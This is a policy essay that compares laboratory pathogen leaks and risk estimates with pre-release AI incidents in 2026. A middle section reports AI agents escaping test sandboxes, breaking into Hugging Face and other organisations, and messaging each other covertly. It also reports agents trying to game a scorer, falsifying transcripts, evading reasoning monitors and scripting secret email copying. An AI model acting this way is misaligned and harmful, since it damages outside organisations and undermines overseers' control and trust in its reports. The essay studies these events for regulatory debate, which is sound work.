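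American intelligence agencies are divided over the origin of COVID-19. According to a memo of 17 January 2025, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across agencies, still favoured an animal origin. The memo describes both explanations as plausible. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained the memo through a lawsuit in June 2026 and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

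None of the agencies that lean towards a laboratory accident has high confidence. The FBI's confidence is moderate, and the Department of Energy's and the CIA's is low, according to Hart in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory theory. He quotes from a less redacted version of the memo that officials released in November 2026. *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the CIA's change of view didn't come from new intelligence. In 2021 the agencies that favoured an animal origin also had low confidence. Two agencies have since changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but the published memo hides which ones and in which direction.

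American political leaders have taken a firmer position. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, published documents that she said linked the pandemic to US-funded research in Wuhan, and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US institute for infectious diseases, of lying to Congress about it. Çebi Demir noted in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading Congress. He considers both explanations plausible but thinks the evidence favours an animal origin.

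New evidence could still settle where the virus came from. American intelligence officials wrote in 2023 that proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would be significant evidence for a laboratory origin. Samples showing that animals in the market's supply chain had carried a direct ancestor of the virus would be strong evidence for a natural origin. The January 2025 memo mentions plans for an independent panel of outside experts, but U.S. Right to Know couldn't establish whether the panel ever met.

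### Enhanced pathogens and missing reports

Very few known leaks involved a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, the kind at issue in the gain-of-function dispute. The 1977 influenza closely matched an old natural strain, and if it came from a vaccine trial, scientists had probably weakened it. The SARS infections came from a virus that had recently spread naturally. The Soviet military had grown and processed the Sverdlovsk anthrax for missiles, which made it more dangerous to breathe, but this is different from giving a virus new properties.

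The nearest known case is a smallpox outbreak on the Aral Sea in 1971. Manheim and Lewis cite an account that Soviet scientists were testing an enhanced strain on an island when it infected someone on a passing ship. The ship carried the disease to a city in what is now Kazakhstan. Officials quarantined thousands of people and vaccinated more than 50,000 to stop the outbreak.

The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that such research is safe, because few laboratories do it and we would expect few accidents even if each experiment were quite risky. The argument for especially strict rules on enhanced pathogens therefore rests mainly on estimates of how bad one leak could be. The historical record does directly support rules on containment, staff training and accident reporting for anyone who handles dangerous pathogens.

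Compulsory reporting would answer some of the remaining questions. Blacksell and colleagues want a formal worldwide system. To produce an accident rate, it would have to record how many people work with each pathogen as well as how many accidents occur. Anonymous surveys like Belgium's could check how much laboratories leave out. The system would also need to cover near misses, because serious leaks are too rare to show which laboratories are getting worse. Borelli's proposal that AI companies report harmful incidents would also produce evidence, whether or not his comparison with virology is sound.

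A reporting law works only where the government wants to find out what happened. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died on 2 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The plague may have escaped from a lab in Siberia* reports that doctors placed about 200 of her contacts under observation, amid rumours that she had broken a test tube of plague bacteria. Russia's health agency gave the cause as pneumonia of unknown origin and said it had found no microbes connected with her work. WHO said nobody had officially confirmed the cause of death.

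## Do AI systems cause harm before release?

AI systems have harmed outsiders before release, although the known damage is to computers and private data rather than to anyone's health. In the clearest cases, from 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. These cases contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's original claim, which the two have since softened, that AI's risks arise only from deployment. But the break-ins only partly resemble a laboratory leak, so they don't settle whether AI needs the same rules as pathogen laboratories.

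### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to a research model that it never meant to release and that only a few employees used. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

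OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up and looked for other ways to earn a passing score. On 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They also used this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details they had found online and security flaws in its systems.

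OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and took no part, while others noted that it was outside their task but carried on.

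OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any they got by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for that, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected login details for several internal systems and copied some private data to publicly visible places. They also misused an account at a storage company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace many credentials. The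 attack did no known physical harm.

METR's account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so most of what is publicly known about the company's earlier mistakes comes from the company itself.

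### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents and states that the company didn't know which model was behind them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual behaviour in its own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in. That match on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, led OpenAI to conclude that its agents were probably responsible.

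OpenAI could have found out much sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Its technical report describes these among others:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission.
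- 27 June: a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: after the software service crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

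The leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not understand that agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

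The trouble began during training, before the July tests. On 13 May an agent in a training experiment used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the computers around a task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded these attempts. Training can therefore put outsiders at risk before testing begins, though the May incident did little damage.

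### Other cases in 2026

The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a government health site, also involved OpenAI's models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Meta disclosed that its agents had also reached an outside organisation. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in the three companies' disclosures for July and August.

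Cross also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. This is the closest available figure to an accident rate for AI, but it applies only to the institute's tests. Nobody has published a comparable figure for companies' ordinary training and internal work.

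In October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked AI agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents reportedly ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account on andreyex.ru, says that about 40 agents searched Epoch's live website for administrators' login details, and some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Because an outside company ran the agents, the case is better evidence about careless use than about harm inside a developer.

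OpenAI has had further incidents since July. On 20 September a research model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another attempt to get past a sandbox. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them.

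The total may be much larger. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports rather than 80 confirmed attacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor, like the near misses that Canadian laboratories must report.

### What the developers did

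OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, is that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. This is very close to Chan's argument for regulating development. OpenAI had partly accepted that argument in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk, whether or not the company planned to release it.

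The September escape led OpenAI to halt the training and testing of its most capable models for a second time, for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and no longer connects frontier training to the live internet. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

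These measures cost money and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for monitoring during development at 20 per cent. In November OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study models during training runs and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

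OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, and each pause followed an escape. The pauses show that a developer can stop dangerous work quickly, but not that it will do so before an accident or while a rival is gaining on it.

### Comparison with a laboratory leak

The table compares the 2026 cases with escapes of dangerous pathogens.

| Feature | Pathogen leak | AI cases in 2026 | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
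| Hazard before release | Present once the laboratory has the pathogen | Present during training and testing | Strong |
| Containment failure | Faulty equipment or human error | Agents used security flaws, or routes that staff had left open | Strong |
| Discovery by outsiders | Possible when neighbours or livestock fall ill | Hugging Face found and disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved | Strong in July |
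| Self-sustained spread | Possible if the disease passes between people | No known case of a model copying itself to outside computers and continuing to run | Not shown |
| Reversibility | Deaths and established epidemics are permanent | Companies repaired most of the damage, but can't be sure of recovering copied data | Weak |
| Number harmed | From nobody to millions | A small number of organisations and some of their users, with no known injuries | Like most leaks, unlike the worst |

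Something like the spread of a pathogen did happen inside OpenAI. Agents passed on methods of escape, and a new message system appeared within days after OpenAI cleared the old one. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. This is similar to the problem a laboratory has when it has not fully cleaned a contaminated room.

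But this spread depended on OpenAI, because the agents ran on its computers and their messages dwindled as their test runs ended. To spread as influenza does, a model would have to copy its weights to outside machines powerful enough to run it, keep running after its developer had shut down the original, and then copy itself again. The comparison with a contagious pathogen would be much stronger if that happened even once, but until then the chemical plant is a closer match.

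The July incident was easy to reverse because OpenAI still controlled the model, but shutting everything down took several days. The company reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

The small amount of harm doesn't by itself distinguish AI from pathogen research, since few of the laboratory escapes that Blacksell and colleagues listed are known to have infected outsiders. Governments regulate pathogen laboratories mainly because a rare leak could be disastrous, and natural epidemics of the same diseases are part of the evidence for that. No comparable AI disaster has happened, so people who fear one have to argue from what models can do in tests.

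### Theft of model weights

Theft is another danger before release, and unlike the July attack, it requires no misbehaviour by the model. An employee, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights and run them elsewhere. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a closer precedent for this than any accidental leak, because someone with access probably took the material on purpose.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a developer might not notice the theft. A stolen research model could also behave worse than the public version, because many of a company's safeguards are programs and instructions separate from the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. A thief who stole only the weights would not have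 these safeguards, and one who stole both could leave the safeguards out.

The July incident is indirect evidence that model weights can be stolen. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached some of its stored credentials. Access to a cluster doesn't necessarily include access to the weights, but a skilled human intruder might have gone further. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and tightened access to its other models.

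There is less evidence of actual thefts. The usual example, Meta's LLaMA, leaked after Meta had begun sharing it with researchers. A confirmed theft from a developer that had kept its model private would greatly strengthen the case for compulsory security standards. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because spies and embarrassed companies have little reason to disclose a theft.

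Existing law forbids stealing trade secrets and breaking into computers. Those laws punish the thief, who may be abroad, and generally don't specify how well a developer must protect its models.

### The case for outside rules

Supporters of outside rules can point out that OpenAI applied more safeguards to its products, where a failure could lose it customers, than to its tests, where the July failure largely harmed Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office makes the same complaint in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. An outside inspector might have asked why the monitoring software wasn't running, or got the test stopped in June.

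Outsiders also depend on developers for information. In September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out voluntary rules for disclosing misbehaviour and included six reports of recent cases. Two months later *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported the state's allegation that the company had refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The dispute still suggests that a government may need a clear legal right to see the records. METR has called for independent investigators to trace serious incidents to their causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

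Later models may leave fewer signs of misbehaviour. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the events of July were a major warning shot and possibly the last.

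### The case for better security and existing law

The opposing view is that OpenAI made familiar security mistakes and can correct them. A security manager argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the main lesson concerns unintended paths through a network, which security teams have dealt with for decades. In some of the 2026 cases, staff had left a route to the internet open while telling the model it was in a simulation. Fixing that requires careful engineers more than a new regulator. OpenAI's estimate that its existing tools would have caught the July agents also supports this view.

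Existing law may also be enough to punish carelessness. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If California wins, it will have shown that a state can apply existing law to testing before release. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. No court has ruled on the claims.

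Computer-crime law is a poorer fit because it is aimed mainly at people who break in knowingly, and OpenAI says nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the attack, or stretch the law to cover recklessness. Civil suits avoid this problem, but they usually come after the damage. California sued four months after the attack, and that kind of delay matters far more for irreversible harm than for stolen data that a company can replace.

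Better isolation also has limits. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research systems, which is evidence against relying on a sandbox alone. However, the agent gained only limited access, and OpenAI stopped the work. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Stronger isolation does not change the training that rewarded agents for looking for gaps.

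*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a version of the resilience argument alongside the lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI safety to the road improvements and seat belts that made cars safe enough for wide use. That argument suits released products, but the system that harmed Hugging Face in July was unreleased and had got out of its test environment.

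### Evidence that would favour each side

A serious escape from a test that used every known precaution would strengthen the case for outside rules, because simple carelessness could not explain it. Proof that a developer had hidden a harmful incident, or had restarted risky work early to keep up with a competitor, would also strengthen the case. The four organisations now examining OpenAI might find such evidence, and the California court might too if it orders the company to hand over its records.

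Several years of frontier training without serious escapes would support relying on better security and existing law, provided that outsiders could check the records and models had kept improving. A falling rate of unauthorised actions in repeated government tests would also support this approach, as long as the models weren't just recognising the tests. A lack of incidents known only from companies' own announcements would be much weaker evidence, since on 15 July 2026 OpenAI had announced no break-in either.

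## Can the danger be estimated before the work is done?

A rule that applies before development depends on a judgement about harm that hasn't happened yet. Nuclear physicists and virologists have both tried to quantify that judgement. The physicists did this well once and badly once, and the virologists produced two estimates for the same kind of experiment that differ by a factor of about 40 million.

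### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, Edward Teller and other physicists working on the American bomb asked whether one might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and a hot enough explosion would make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too, spreading the reaction around the world.

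According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Los Alamos theoretical division head Hans Bethe recalled in 1991 that physicists had ruled out a bomb igniting the atmosphere before the first test in July 1945. Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the detailed calculation in LA-602, a report Los Alamos issued in August 1946, a year after the test.

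A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and the radiation escapes. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the two rates across a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure:

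- Nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. Similar reactions that physicists had measured were at least 16 times less likely.
- Each reaction released the largest possible amount of energy.
- All that energy stayed in the hot air and none of it leaked away with the fragments.

Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb that could heat enough air to that temperature would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In such a large fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off more energy.

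The three physicists had found a limit rather than a probability. They didn't need the true reaction rate, because even the fastest rate they could justify was too slow. But 1.6 is a thin margin when the whole planet is at stake. They acknowledged that air might burn in some more complicated way they hadn't analysed, and that a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because they found the argument complex and the experimental evidence weak, they called further work "highly desirable".

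### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers' best guess for its yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout reached inhabited islands.

The error was in the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, one of the two main forms of lithium, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers had raised the share of lithium-6 to about 40 per cent and expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium. The extra fusion produced more neutrons, which split more of the uranium casing. Fission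 of the casing supplied 10 of the 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the unexpected yield to the designers' failure to foresee how much the fuel would contribute.

The Bravo designers' predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not for the lithium-7 reaction they had left out. Konopinski and his colleagues avoided this kind of mistake by assuming that every reaction they could think of went as fast as possible. If the Bravo designers had treated lithium-7 the same way, they would have predicted a higher maximum and could have cleared a wider area.

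The earlier calculation still held after Bravo's unexpectedly large explosion. The device took up about 7 cubic metres, far less than a bomb would need to threaten the atmosphere.

### Expected deaths in a laboratory-year

Estimates of the danger of pathogen research start from past accidents, because nobody can calculate from first principles how often a technician will make a mistake, the way physicists can calculate how fast air loses heat.

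The main dispute concerns H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In late 2014, soon after the US government had paused funding for such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths it might cause. Their method comes down to one formula:

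expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(infection) × P(sustained spread, given an infection) × deaths if it spreads

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. They filled in the three terms as follows:

1. **Infection.** American laboratories working with select agents had reported 4 infections at BSL-3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year.
2. **Spread.** Simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent.
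3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die.

The estimate runs from about 1,700 deaths (0.002 × 0.05 × 17 million) to about 1.9 million (0.002 × 0.6 × 1.6 billion). Lipsitch and Inglesby published a similar range, 2,000 to 1.4 million. They put the smallest death toll from a pandemic at 2 million, which looks like a slip, because their own inputs give 17 million and only that number leads to their result of 2,000.

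These figures are averages. In nearly every laboratory-year, nobody outside the laboratory would die, but roughly one in every 1,000 to 10,000 would start a pandemic. Separate records from the US institute for infectious diseases show 3 infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years. At that rate, the expected toll is between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

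Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work usually take more precautions than BSL-3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the calculation divided BSL-3 infections alone by the laboratory-years of all select agent laboratories, which understates the rate. Laboratories in some other countries may also be less careful than American ones.

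### The Rotterdam reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied within weeks. He had led the Rotterdam experiments, and he argued that an estimate should reflect the precautions in his own laboratory. He adjusted the chance of infection first:

- None of the reported American infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as less than one in 70,000 worker-years.
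- His staff worked in pairs and handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets. He assumed that these and other measures cut the risk at least tenfold.
- A vaccine that is 65 per cent effective would cut it to about a third.
- Prompt treatment with antiviral drugs would cut it to a fifth.

This gave one infection per 10 million worker-years, or one per million years for a laboratory with ten workers. He then also reduced the same 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread. He assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would give off a hundred times less virus, and that quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 people to one or none, another factor of 100. He halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

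He concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The table compares his inputs, per laboratory-year, with those of the estimate he was responding to.

| Input | 2014 estimate | Rotterdam reply | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that it spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000-fold |
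| Deaths if it spreads | 17 million–1.6 billion | Lower, but no figure given | Unknown |
| Years between pandemics | 1,000–10,000 | 33 billion or more | 40 million-fold |

Most of the gap comes from the chance of spread, and nearly all of the difference there comes from the two factors of 100, for reduced virus and for quarantine. Fouchier cited clinical studies for the first but had no measurement of how well laboratories quarantine staff after accidents. He also admitted he didn't know how much safer his building was and had assumed the factor of ten.

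### Which estimate is better?

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten "arbitrary" and objected to most of the other reductions, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

If something has never happened in a given number of trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent a year for each laboratory, not far below the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. High-containment laboratories in several other countries, including Singapore and Taiwan, had reported viral infections.

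Another problem is double counting. Many of the workers in the American records had already received vaccines and drugs, and some became infected anyway, so reducing that infection rate again for the same protections counts them twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that a vaccine and a drug together would cut the amount of virus by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100, and only if the strain was vulnerable to both.

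Most importantly, quarantine and drugs work only if somebody notices the accident. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could reduce the chance of spread by about tenfold at most, however strict it was for the other nine. During the Beijing SARS leak, the virus reached the relatives of laboratory workers. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless, and cabinets like Fouchier's can't protect people in a building where nobody knows the virus is present.

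Fouchier was still right that a careful laboratory deserves credit for its precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed. If we start from their infection rate, grant him the tenfold safer building and an eightfold benefit from vaccines and drugs, and assume that quarantine cuts the risk tenfold, the laboratory would cause a pandemic about once in 700,000 to 8 million years. The expected toll would be 2 to 2,400 deaths a year. This compromise also rests on guesses, but it shows how much the answer depends on accidents nobody notices.

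The ferret argument created a problem for Fouchier's side. In 2011 he had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferret results are a poor guide to the risk in people, his virus is less dangerous, but the research is also less useful for predicting which natural strains threaten us. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to people. The risk would fall by three quarters, to a level they still considered very high, but health officials who relied on the research would target the wrong strain three times out of four.

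The formula also leaves out benefits. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3 per cent a year. If a laboratory created a 0.01 per cent yearly risk of an equally deadly pandemic, its research would offset that risk by making natural pandemics only about 0.3 per cent less likely. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the research should be compared with other flu research, which the same money could fund at far less risk. Neither side had measured how many pandemics or deaths any of this research prevents.

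### The Gryphon assessment

The US government wanted a better answer, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which spent eight months on a report of about a thousand pages. Casagrande (2016) summarised it for the government's biosecurity advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team used the same three terms but estimated each one with detailed models. They traced the steps by which a spill or a torn glove could infect someone, then simulated how an outbreak might escape local control and spread worldwide.

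Their main results compare one kind of work with another:

- A flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of patients would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits would pose less risk than the 1918 flu.
- Making bird flu spread more easily between people would greatly increase the risk, and no other change to it would.
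- Work with pandemic flu at BSL-3 was about a tenth as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal flu at BSL-2. For the SARS virus the figure was 3 per cent.
- Theft mattered about as much as accidents. If a thief secretly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents.

The team also concluded that nobody can use results from caged ferrets to calculate how fast a virus would spread in a human city. This undermines both Fouchier's halving of the risk and any estimate that assumes a ferret virus would behave like a human pandemic strain.

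NIH had asked for the absolute risk, meaning the chance of an accident in a year. Ritterson and Casagrande explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) why they couldn't supply it. Human error was the largest source of risk. They estimated a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the only direct measurements of human error they found in biological work came from a study of bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

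In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) objected that he had less than a month to comment, so he reviewed only the chapter on accidents. The comparison with 1918 is less reassuring than it sounds, since that flu killed tens of millions of people. Gryphon's team described benefits in words such as "critical" without estimating their size, so officials couldn't calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

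Other researchers used the report to calculate absolute numbers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the yearly chance of a pandemic from an American laboratory accident at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. The researchers doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that three quarters of the work happens abroad. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, a 50-fold range, and it assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, warns that misuse is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what malicious people decide to do.

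Gryphon's comparisons were still useful. An official who doesn't know the exact risk can use them to decide which experiments need the closest scrutiny.

### Why AI has no such formula

The same formula for frontier AI would include the chance that a model escapes or someone steals it, the chance that nobody can stop it, and the harm that follows, but each term is harder to estimate.

There is at least one measured rate for AI escapes. The UK AI Security Institute saw unauthorised actions in 8 per cent of test runs. An infection rate from one virus experiment gives some guide to the next, because a technician is about as likely to drop a tube whatever it contains. An AI escape, however, depends partly on the model's own ability to find gaps, so the rate for one model may be a poor guide to the rate for a more capable successor.

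No known model has copied itself to outside computers and kept running. The statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used lets us infer something about the risk from a record without accidents, but only if we know the number of trials and the trials are similar. Strong models differ from weak ones, so thousands of safe runs with weak models don't put an upper limit on the risk from a strong one.

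The last term has no historical basis for AI. Epidemiologists know roughly what share of the world a flu pandemic infects because several have happened, but no AI system has caused a disaster on that scale.

Developers test what a model can do after they have trained it, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to predict the results. The tests can also become too easy, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A perfect score shows only that the model's ability is at or above the test's limit.

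### The numbers that exist for AI

Recent attempts to estimate the danger for AI are much less precise than the flu calculations. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives its probabilities in words such as "very unlikely", which can't be multiplied by a number of deaths to calculate expected deaths.

When OpenAI added the software that surrounds ChatGPT, its models' hacking during ExploitGym fell a hundredfold. Unlike Fouchier's two factors of 100, this figure came from an experiment, but it applies to one set of tasks and only while those safeguards are in place.

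Other estimates rely on expert judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in a given year. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if there were also safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

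This is the nearest AI equivalent of the Lipsitch and Inglesby calculation, and it helpfully separates the danger from the effect of precautions. But every number is a judgement, and most of the specialists were wrong about the only one that could be checked. They expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but researchers soon found that a model already on the market had done so.

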